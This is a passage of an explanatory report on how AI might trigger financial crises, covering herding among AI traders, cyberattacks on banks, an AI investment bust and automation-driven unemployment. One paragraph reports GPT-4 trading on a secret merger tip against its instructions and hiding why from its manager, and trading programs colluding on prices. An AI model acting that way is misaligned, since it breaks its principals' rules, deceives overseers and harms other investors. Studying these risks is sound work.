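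High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They did not want to keep them, so they soon began selling, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the market's volume, which made the program sell faster. Other buyers withdrew, and the disruption spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day.

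The fall in the futures market stopped when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise. Most shares were near their earlier prices by three o'clock. The exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, and the Dow closed about 3 per cent down.

Prices recovered quickly because nothing had happened to the companies themselves. A crash like this becomes a financial crisis only if investors with large debts have to sell while prices are low, or if prices stay low long enough to bankrupt lenders.

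The flash crash involved simple programs, and the one that set it off was following its instructions. A better precedent for the worry about shared models is August 2007, when many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold quickly, which hurt every other fund with a similar strategy and made some of them sell too. The funds' managers had arrived at much the same portfolio before that week and did not copy one another during it.

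AI could make such similarity more common. An article in the IMF's magazine in December 2023 warned that relying on only a few AI models "could put herd mentality on steroids." Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, said in a 2024 speech (published in Eurasia Review as *Crisis Amplifier?*) that financial firms were replacing their older trading algorithms with models that learn on their own and that even experts can find hard to understand.

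Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann give the most developed account of what might follow in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024). In a moment of stress, a bank or fund can stay in the market or run, meaning that it sells its assets and stops lending. Staying is profitable if the others stay and ruinous if they run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running costs a fund 1, while staying earns it 2 if the others stay and costs it 20 if they run. If *q* is the chance that the others run, the fund should stay as long as

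2(1 − *q*) − 20*q* > −1,

which means as long as *q* is below about 14 per cent. A small change in the estimate can therefore reverse the decision. Human traders make different estimates and reach them at different times, so some are still buying while others sell. Funds that use the same model and the same data may all cross the line together.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI can make markets more stable in some conditions and less stable in others. If AI trading systems all stay in the market, they can absorb a small shock that would have frightened human traders. After a large shock, however, a crisis that once took days or weeks might develop in minutes or hours. AI could then make crises rarer but worse, and regulators would learn little from a long quiet period about how safe markets were.

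The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* in December 2025. The report, by Stephen Cecchetti and three colleagues, mainly treats AI as worsening familiar weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, many firms owning the same assets, and reliance on suppliers that would be hard to replace. Its reasons include uniform models, speed and excessive trust in AI. The report analyzes how harm could arise but does not measure how similar real trading systems are.

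Experiments have begun to test part of the claim. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to financial professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn. Each sees the past trades and gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. After each trade, the price moves to reflect the information in it.

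In the basic version, a rational trader never follows the crowd. Suppose earlier purchases have pushed the price to 80, which implies an 80 per cent chance that the asset is worth 100. A trader whose hint is bad should then put that chance at

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent,

and should sell at 80 although everyone else has been buying. The professionals had made the rational choice only about half the time. The language models generally did so more often, relying on their own hint and seldom joining a trend.

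In a second version, herding is sometimes rational because the price adjusts slowly. Whoever sets the price does not know whether there has been any news. Traders who do know can learn more from a run of purchases than the price reflects, so they may profit by ignoring a weak hint of their own. When the economists explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd in these cases. The models also showed some human biases.

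These results are reassuring about one kind of herding, in which a trader abandons good information to follow others. They are much less informative about the danger in August 2007. Each model in the experiment received its own hint, but a thousand funds that send the same news story to the same model may all get the same hint. They could then all sell without imitating each other. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), a study in which language models traded with one another in a simulated stock market, raises the concern that similar models may respond to the same prompt in similar ways. Nobody has yet shown how strong this effect would be in a real market, where firms add their own data, instructions and limits on losses.

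None of this requires misalignment in the narrow sense, because a fund that sells early in a panic may be doing what its owner wants. But some evidence suggests that trading systems can also act against instructions or the law. In an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), GPT-4 managed an imaginary portfolio under pressure to improve its results. It usually traded on a tip about a secret merger, although its instructions clearly prohibited this, and then usually hid the reason from its manager. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simpler trading programs, which learned by trial and error in a simulated market, colluded to keep their profits high without being told to and without communicating. Insider dealing and collusion harm other investors, but neither would obviously cause a general crash.

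### A cyberattack that destroys confidence

A solvent bank can still fail if customers who cannot see their balances decide to move their money elsewhere. An attack on one bank can also harm others. Banks use incoming payments from one another to fund outgoing ones throughout the day, so when a large bank stops paying, the rest begin to run short of cash. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, modelled this for the main American payment network. They estimated that disabling any one of the five most active banks would significantly affect 38 per cent of the network on average. If the other banks reacted by holding on to their cash, the missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily output.

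Vamvakidis and Wu also worry about attacks on cloud providers and software platforms, because these connect institutions that otherwise have little to do with each other. They report that in more than 70 per cent of cases so far in 2026, software suppliers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. That is more than double the share in 2021, when suppliers typically had close to 300 days. The share is also 20 percentage points higher than a year ago, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

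The number covers flaws that attackers are known to have used, across all kinds of software. It means that a bank can install every update promptly and still be exposed, but not that attackers can break into 70 per cent of banks. AI is one plausible reason for the change, since models can now find and combine flaws with little help, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. In April, after Anthropic announced a new model with strong hacking abilities, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that the global monetary system was not ready for such risks, as The News International reported in *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026).

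Two cyberattacks by criminals in 2023 give some idea of how an attack on one firm can disrupt financial markets. In January, a gang called LockBit locked the systems of ION, a company whose software many brokers used to process trades in futures and options. Brokers had to process trades by hand, and an American regulator postponed its weekly market report for several weeks. In November, an attack claimed by the same gang disabled the New York trading arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit could not settle its trades in American government bonds, and staff reportedly delivered settlement details on a USB stick. The unit owed another bank, BNY Mellon, $9 billion until its parent company sent money.

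Neither attack caused a panic. Each hit one firm while the rest of the system kept working, and people could find a slow substitute. An attack on a central payment system would be harder to work around, and one that quietly altered records would be worse, because banks would not know which balances to trust. Some American banks store a protected copy of their customers' account data every night for this reason. A good copy would help restore the records, though customers might take longer to regain confidence.

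### A collapse in AI investment

Firms have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres in the expectation that AI will earn the money back. If it does not, they may be unable to repay what they borrowed. The IMF says this could also happen if AI works well but needs less hardware than investors had assumed. Markets reacted to that possibility on a small scale on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had cost little to train. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Shareholders bore that loss, and no crisis followed.

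Debt changes the outcome of a fall in share prices, because lenders still expect repayment. The largest operators of data centres, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Business Times reports that hyperscalers now issue 10 per cent of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds relatively safe, so pension funds and insurers hold many of them.

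Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker records $10 billion in sales and its shares rise, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal may still be legitimate, since the developer gets real chips and may earn real money with them. But if the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

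Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 such deals since 2023, which provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Debt makes up just over two-thirds of the funding. According to Realtid's *IMF*, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said in October 2025 that the boom was mostly financed with equity, so a fall in prices need not spread to the financial system. In the spring of 2026 the IMF still judged the effect of circular financing on stability to be modest. By that October it was more worried, and the growth in borrowing is a reasonable explanation.

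Investors have borrowed too. When the value of a fund's assets falls, its lenders can demand more security, and the fund has to sell. If a fund holds assets worth *A*, owns λ times as much as its own capital and wants to keep that ratio, a price fall of *x* forces it to sell assets worth

*x*(λ − 1)*A*.

For example, a fund with $100 million of its own money and $300 million in shares has a ratio of shares to own money of 3. If the shares fall 10 per cent, it has to sell $60 million of them to return to that ratio, which pushes prices down further. A fund with no debt would not have to sell. Realtid relays the IMF's example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money in July on large, concentrated bets on AI. Its lenders demanded more security and it had to sell, but the wider market absorbed this one fund's sales.

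Ordinary people are more exposed to a correction than they may realise. In the autumn of 2025, seven companies made up 33 per cent of the S&P 500, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). A pension that tracked the index therefore had about a third of its money in those seven companies, most of them heavily involved in AI.

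UA.News' *IMF chief Georgieva warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks* cites an IMF scenario of a collapse in which American shares fall 20 per cent and world output by 2028 is 1.1 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of somewhat more than $1 trillion a year. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026), so output in this scenario would still be rising, and the damage would fall well short of a depression.

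The IMF stress-tests banks to see whether they could survive a harsher downturn. In its adverse scenario, banks holding 22 per cent of the world's banking assets end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The IMF still considers banks resilient overall, and MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* quotes it as calling the weaker ones "pockets of weakness." A bank that falls below the requirement is not necessarily insolvent, but it usually has to raise money or lend less. The results are more reassuring for banks than for the funds and insurers that have taken on much of the lending, some of which hold assets they could not sell quickly.

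Past busts give reasons for both calm and alarm. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, lost over three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild. American subprime mortgages, which were home loans to people with poor credit records, came to about $1.3 trillion in 2007. Losses on them helped to start the worst financial crisis since the 1930s because banks had borrowed heavily to hold them, often with loans due within days or weeks, and nobody knew which banks were in trouble. The AI boom looks more like the dot-com years in that its biggest companies are very profitable, but it has been relying more on debt, as banks did before the 2007 crisis.

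On 16 November, Georgieva said that the world economy was "standing on one leg" and that a faltering in AI investment could cause financial instability. The Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026) reports that she put circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion and called this "not a huge size, but it is a rapid increase." She also described recent market movements as orderly and unlikely to cause wider disruption, though the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia had lost more than $1 trillion in market value over the previous month. An analyst at the bank UBS estimated that the AI sector could lose at least $50 billion in funding if Nvidia withdrew from circular deals.

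Erin Browne, an under-secretary at the US Treasury, argued that the IMF should give more weight to the chance that AI does better than expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *IMF Chief Says AI Is Strengthening Global Economy*. The IMF estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point to annual world growth over the next decade. That growth would make much of the debt easy to repay, provided the revenue arrives before the repayments are due.

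Alignment research can do little about a company that has borrowed too much. It might, however, help prevent a serious accident that would make customers or governments stop using AI, after which investors might quickly lose confidence. Lenders could also lose money if the AI industry succeeds, because workers who lose their jobs to AI may default on their mortgages, as in a scenario by the research firm Citrini.

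### What could contain a crisis

Trading halts deal with a sudden shortage of buyers. Since the flash crash, American exchanges have automatically paused trading in any share whose price moves too far too fast. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, stops again at 13 per cent, and closes for the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. Because halts are automatic, AI traders cannot avoid them just by trading faster.

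Trading halts can still go wrong. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate halts in American shares and funds made it hard for traders to tell what assets were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt and abandoned it within a week, after investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. An AI system that can calculate how close the market is to a halt might sell even sooner. Halts also cover only particular exchanges, so sellers can turn to other markets, including cryptocurrency exchanges that never close.

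If companies let AI agents manage their cash, the agents could empty a weak bank within minutes of a worrying headline. Deposit insurance removes the reason for most savers to run, but in the United States it covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so it does little for companies with large balances. At Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender popular with technology firms, over 90 per cent of deposits were above the limit. On 9 March 2023 its customers, with only telephones and group chats, withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost less than $17 billion over about ten days in 2008.

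Central banks can lend to a sound bank that has run out of cash, or buy assets that nobody else will. In September 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds to meet demands from their lenders, and each sale pushed prices down and led to more demands. The Bank of England stepped in after about five days and ended the spiral by buying just over £19 billion of bonds, far less than it had said it was ready to spend.

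A crisis moving at machine speed would put the most strain on emergency lending by central banks, because officials need time to find out which firms are in trouble and whether they are sound. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, could not transfer enough assets to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow against them. Central banks also cannot restore a corrupted database or make an unprofitable data centre profitable, although they can supply other firms with cash while the owners take their losses.

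Governments and central banks may have less freedom to help than they did in 2008 or 2020. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that governments already have high debts and that inflation is rising again, so a rescue with new money or lower interest rates could make inflation worse. Realtid reports that 14 of 33 major central banks had raised interest rates since the second quarter. The IMF therefore puts more weight on prevention, including limits on how much the AI sector can borrow and how much banks can lend to it.

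Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities build their own AI systems to monitor the market, and that they set up emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. The lending would then not have to wait for a committee to meet. But every trading system could also predict when the central bank would lend, and a system that learns from profit might find ways to bring those conditions about.

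## Could AI that works as intended cause mass unemployment and a collapse in spending?

When an employer replaces a worker with AI, it saves a wage, but the shops and landlords that received part of that wage lose income. If many employers do this at once, and the people they lay off cannot find comparable work, sales could fall across the economy and push firms into more lay-offs. This could happen even if AI systems work as intended and there is no AI investment bust.

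The worry goes back at least to the economist David Ricardo in 1821. So far, new kinds of work have eventually replaced the jobs that machines took over. AI might remove jobs faster than new ones appear, or take the new ones as well.

### Citrini's scenario

The best-known account of how this could end in a crash is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, published on 22 February 2026 by CitriniResearch, which analyses markets for investors. The piece is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction."

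In the scenario, companies begin replacing office workers with AI agents in early 2026, and profits and share prices rise. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its costs have fallen by $15 million, while its employees have lost $30 million in pay. A company with weak sales would normally put off buying equipment, but in the scenario weak sales do not slow the spread of AI because companies can buy more of it and still cut their total costs.

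The lay-offs then reduce other firms' income. ServiceNow, a software company, charges clients for each employee who uses its products, so a client that cuts 15 per cent of its staff also cancels 15 per cent of its licences. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. People who lose good jobs take worse ones, which drives down pay in those jobs too. One product manager on $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. People who still have jobs save more in case they lose them.

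Spending falls a long way because well-paid people do so much of it. CitriniResearch says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and guesses that losing 2 per cent of white-collar jobs would cut non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Their savings let these people keep living much as before for two or three quarters, so the official figures look healthy until the slump is well under way.

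Debt turns the recession into a crash. Private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have lent heavily to software firms, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. The customers stop renewing, and the firms begin to default in 2027. Many of the loans turn out to have been funded with life insurance customers' savings, and regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital against them. Markets crash that November. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent, shares are 38 per cent below their October 2026 peak, and San Francisco house prices have fallen 11 per cent in a year. Lenders have started to worry about the country's $13 trillion of mortgages, including those of borrowers with excellent credit who had good salaries when they borrowed.

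By those figures alone, the scenario is a deep recession with a financial crisis starting. American unemployment was higher in 1982, and shares fell further after both 2000 and 2007. The scenario is more frightening than such a recession because nothing has begun to reverse the fall by June 2028.

CitriniResearch blames "a feedback loop with no natural brake." But a loop can feed on itself and still die out. Suppose that 100 lay-offs reduce spending by enough to cause another 40, which cause another 16, and so on. The total comes to about 167. If each round is a fraction *g* of the one before, the total is

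1 / (1 − *g*)

times the first round, and it grows without limit only if *g* is 1 or more. Nothing in the memo suggests a value for *g*. The scenario depends more on AI improving every quarter, so that firms keep making new lay-offs that have nothing to do with weak sales. That could happen, but then the speed at which firms adopt AI matters more than the loop.

American shares slid sharply the day after the memo appeared, and commentators blamed the memo, according to FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction." Investors had already been through a year of sell-offs over AI, so the slide is better evidence that they were nervous than that the scenario is plausible. Soon afterwards, Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE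 BOOM* reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise.

### How the scenario compares with 2026

In Citrini's scenario for October 2026, the S&P 500 is near 8,000 and American job openings have fallen below 5.5 million, 15 per cent fewer than a year earlier, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening.

The share price is a poor test, because people who expected AI to make everyone richer also expected shares to rise. The jobs figures are more useful. With 5.5 million openings, a ratio of 1.7 unemployed people per opening implies about 9.4 million unemployed. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) gives an October labour force of 170.7 million and an unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent, or about 7 million unemployed. So even if openings did fall to 5.5 million, the ratio was below 1.3. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why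 Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reports roughly one opening for every unemployed person in June. Job adverts on the website Indeed were 7.9 per cent above the previous year's level, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026). Adverts on one site are not the official count of openings, but a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with a 15 per cent fall in openings.

Pay lagged behind prices, as the scenario predicted. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent in the year to November, while consumer prices were rising at 3.8 per cent in October. AI is not the obvious cause, though. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) points to fuel prices, which the war in Iran had driven up. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December to control inflation. In the scenario, by contrast, long-term rates are falling by then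 because bond traders foresee a slump in spending.

### Why firms might automate more than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of one industry to show why companies may go ahead with lay-offs even when they foresee losing customers as a result. Every firm in the model can predict the consequences exactly.

The industry has *N* identical firms, each with *L* tasks. A worker does a task for a wage *w* and AI does it for *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each firm chooses the share *α* of its tasks to automate. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each additional task costs more to integrate. The total integration cost is (*k*/2)*Lα*², where *k* measures the friction.

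Every automated task puts one person out of work. That person recovers a share *η* of the lost wage, through a new job or through benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. The firms divide total sales equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps the whole saving *s* but suffers only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales, and its rivals suffer the rest. Firm *i*'s profit is

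π*ᵢ* = Π₀ + *L*(*sαᵢ* − *ℓᾱ* − (*k*/2)*αᵢ*²),

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and *ᾱ* is the average share automated across the industry. The firm's own choice makes up 1/*N* of that average. Automating slightly more therefore raises its profit as long as *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kαᵢ* is above zero, and it stops at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

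*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. It is zero for a monopoly and widens as the number of competitors grows, whereas economists normally expect competition to improve outcomes.

Suppose AI does a task for 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and people who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay. Then *s* = 0.7*w* and *ℓ* = 0.35*w*. Suppose also that *k* = *w* and there are five firms. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07, or 63 per cent, of its tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their combined profit. Automation adds 0.022*w* per task to profits at 63 per cent, about a third of the 0.061*w* it would add at 35 per cent. Workers' income in the industry falls by 44 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent at the lower level of automation. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70 per cent of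 its tasks and the gain in profit would disappear.

Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so no firm can change the others' behaviour by setting an example. A firm that holds back forgoes the savings and still loses sales because of the other firms' lay-offs. If four of the five firms formed a pact, they would aim for 42 per cent, but each would earn more by breaking it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rival firms lose because of it, would reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms as a group. In the example, the tax is 0.28*w*. A basic income paid to everyone would protect living standards, but it would not change the firms' decisions, because it adds the same amount to sales however much they automate. Better AI makes the problem worse. If AI produces more than a worker does, each firm hopes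 to take customers from the others by automating, but these gains cancel out when all the firms do it.

The results rest on several assumptions. The most important is that, in the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, so every dollar that moves from wages to profits is lost from sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a version in which firms hand all their profits to workers, who spend half of the money in the industry. The five firms would then automate 58 per cent instead of 63. Letting owners spend some of their profits or letting wages fall as unemployment rises also narrows the gap, but neither normally closes it.

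The share of pay that people recover, *η*, matters at least as much. A study of experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early 1980s found that years later they were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. That is a large loss for a family, but it implies an *η* of about 0.75 rather than 0.3. With that value, the five firms would automate about 68 per cent, compared with a joint optimum of about 58 per cent, and would keep 97 per cent of the available gain. If people moved into better-paid work, *η* would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. The trap is therefore severe only if AI leaves people much worse off than past lay-offs did.

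The model also does not describe a depression. It covers one industry, and money that leaves it may be spent in another. For example, an owner who spends higher profits on a boat pays boatbuilders. In the basic version, each firm also produces as much as before and sells all of it at a lower price, so revenue falls but output does not. People who still have an income can then buy more with it. A slump would require something else, such as debt. A firm or household whose income has fallen by a third still owes the bank the same number of dollars, which is why defaults are central to Citrini's scenario.

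### A slower decline through lost saving

*Robots Are Us* (2015), an earlier paper by the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes a decline that takes generations. In its model, young people work and save, and old people live off their savings. Those savings pay for the machines and buildings that the next generation uses. Some of the young write software, and the rest provide services.

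The simulation starts with an advance that makes software last longer before someone has to rewrite it. At first, programmers' work becomes more valuable, so their pay rises and the economy booms. But old code accumulates and competes with new code, so programmers' pay falls and many of them move into service jobs. Young people now earn less and so save less, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines and buildings to work with. Under some assumptions, the economy ends up smaller than before the advance.

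For example, if young people earn 60 and save a third, the next generation inherits capital of 20. If software cuts their pay to 45, they save 15, so the next generation starts with a quarter less capital, and better software may not make up for the loss.

This economy has no mass unemployment, because wages fall until employers want to hire all the workers available. The damage comes from too little investment, and it depends on the young doing most of the saving while the old consume what they own. If the owners of AI reinvest their profits, as the big technology companies have been doing on a huge scale, the stock of capital need not shrink. The economists also found that governments could prevent the decline by transferring income from the generation that gains to those that lose, but that cruder measures, such as forcing companies to share their code, could make things worse.

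### Objections to the spiral

Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, published a reply two days after the Citrini memo. *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) disputes several of the memo's assumptions.

| Objection | Assumption it attacks | Effect in the layoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Lay-offs spread through the economy in about two years | *k* is higher, so firms automate less |
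| Computing becomes expensive | AI keeps getting cheaper | *s* is smaller, so firms automate less |
| Owners spend or invest their profits | Money saved on wages leaves the economy | Each lay-off costs less in sales |
| People find other work | AI can do the new jobs too | *η* is higher, so *ℓ* is smaller |
| Governments replace lost income | Help comes too late or not at all | *η* is higher if the money goes to those who lost their jobs |

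Citadel distinguishes between how fast AI improves and how fast businesses change. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because firms have to reorganise around them and regulators step in. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, the share of people using AI every day at work looked fairly stable. That is decent evidence about 2025, but it predates most of 2026's more capable agents, and one firm can lay people off long before the average worker's habits change.

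The argument about computing is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more chips and electricity than firms now use. The price of computing would rise until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks, and firms would keep people for those tasks. Frank Flight, who wrote the reply, developed this argument two months later in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026). The paper cites Uber's chief technology officer, who said in mid-April that he had already exceeded his AI budget. If the budget was for the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. This supports Flight's point about cost, but it also means Uber wanted much more AI than it had expected. Scarce computing power may delay replacement more than prevent it, since companies are building data centres as fast as they can and the price of any given level of AI performance has been falling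 steeply.

Citadel's argument about profits is stronger. A country's output is, by definition, equal to what buyers spend on it, counting unsold stock as spending by the firm that holds it. Citadel therefore rejects Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. If output is booming, somebody is buying it, even if the buyer is an AI company ordering chips. But this objection applies only to the early part of Citrini's scenario. In the later part, output and spending fall together, which is consistent with the accounting definition, as they did in the 1930s.

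The effect on total spending depends on how much less owners spend than workers. If $100 moves from wages to profits, and workers would have spent $90 of it while owners spend $50, consumer spending falls by $40. Business investment has to rise by the same amount to offset this. For now it is rising quickly, and Hindustan Times reports that data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. An economy that relies on this investment to replace lost wages would be in trouble if lenders lost confidence in AI companies.

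The deepest disagreement is over whether AI will create new work for people. Citadel recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to buy more and kept working. Flight adds that a cheaper input can raise demand for it, as happened with coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI lets one engineer do the work of three, projects that were too expensive become worthwhile, and a firm may hire more engineers. CitriniResearch anticipates this objection with the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and for about twenty years hired more tellers. Cash machines could not do the tellers' other work, but the memo assumes that AI will be able to do most of the new jobs it creates. Past examples cannot settle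 the disagreement, because no earlier machine could have taken over so many kinds of work.

Citadel concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any investment and unlimited computing power. These conditions may be necessary for a permanent fall in demand, but they are too strict a test for severe disruption, which can be temporary. The recession that followed the 2008 banking crisis did not require any of them, and ordinary recessions begin when spending drops faster than prices and policy can adjust.

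A middle possibility is that the economy grows but most workers do not benefit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person rose for decades while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen, who named it, thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. This history gives some support to Citrini's picture of who gains from AI, but it counts against the collapse because Britain's economy kept growing throughout.

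### Could governments replace the lost spending?

In April 2020, American unemployment jumped to almost 15 per cent, well above anything in Citrini's scenario. Congress had already approved about $2 trillion in aid, and households' total disposable income rose that year despite the job losses. A government that borrows in its own currency can replace a lot of lost pay within weeks if it chooses to.

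Replacing the lost income in Citrini's scenario would be expensive but not impossible. An unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent in today's labour force means about 17.4 million people out of work, about 10.5 million more than in November. If each of those additional 10.5 million people had been earning $100,000, replacing their income would cost a little over $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of American output. This estimate excludes the income lost by people who found new jobs at much lower pay.

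In 2020, however, people expected to go back to work, so the aid could be temporary. Payments to people whose jobs never come back would have to continue for years, while the government collected less tax on wages. It would need to tax profits more heavily or keep borrowing. Politicians may also be slow to act when the people losing their jobs are well paid and the stock market is still rising, as in the first year of the scenario.

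The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates. According to Infokava, market prices imply an almost 97 per cent chance that rates will rise to between 4 and 4.25 per cent in December, which would leave about four percentage points to cut before they reached zero. The Fed cut rates by about five points after the summer of 2007, and unemployment still reached 10 per cent. Cheap loans would also help less than in most recessions. A laid-off accountant with no prospect of similar work is unlikely to borrow to buy a car, and a struggling company might borrow to buy more AI.

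Countries that lose work to AI but own little of the AI industry would have fewer options. In the scenario, foreign clients cancel contracts with India's software and services firms, whose exports exceed $200 billion a year. The rupee falls 18 per cent in four months, and by early 2028 India is in preliminary talks with the IMF. The Indian government cannot easily tax the profits of American AI companies to pay its unemployed programmers.

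### What has happened to jobs so far

Many companies say they are replacing workers with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such announcements are weak evidence, because a manager who hired too many people in 2021 would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit the mistake. Flight's team searched the transcripts of 9,646 earnings calls by large American companies and found that firms described AI as an aid to their workers about eight times as often as a replacement for them. This evidence is also weak, because executives choose their words for investors and staff.

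Payroll records provide better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared people in jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with people in less exposed jobs at the same firms, which helps to rule out shrinking firms as the explanation. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 per cent in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs showed no such decline. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent.

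A comparison within firms cannot prove that AI was responsible. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so junior programmers would have suffered even without AI. But the gap has kept widening, which is harder to explain by a shock that is now four years old. Whatever the cause, the effect on national spending would be small, because office workers in their early twenties are a small group and don't earn much. Citrini's spiral would require well-paid workers in their forties to lose their jobs.

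Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although its chief executive, Amodei, has been saying the opposite. In May 2025, he warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

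McCrory and the Stanford team can both be right. Official statistics usually assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. Under this method, a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted as an unemployed programmer, so a fall in entry-level hiring could leave the unemployment rate for programmers unchanged.

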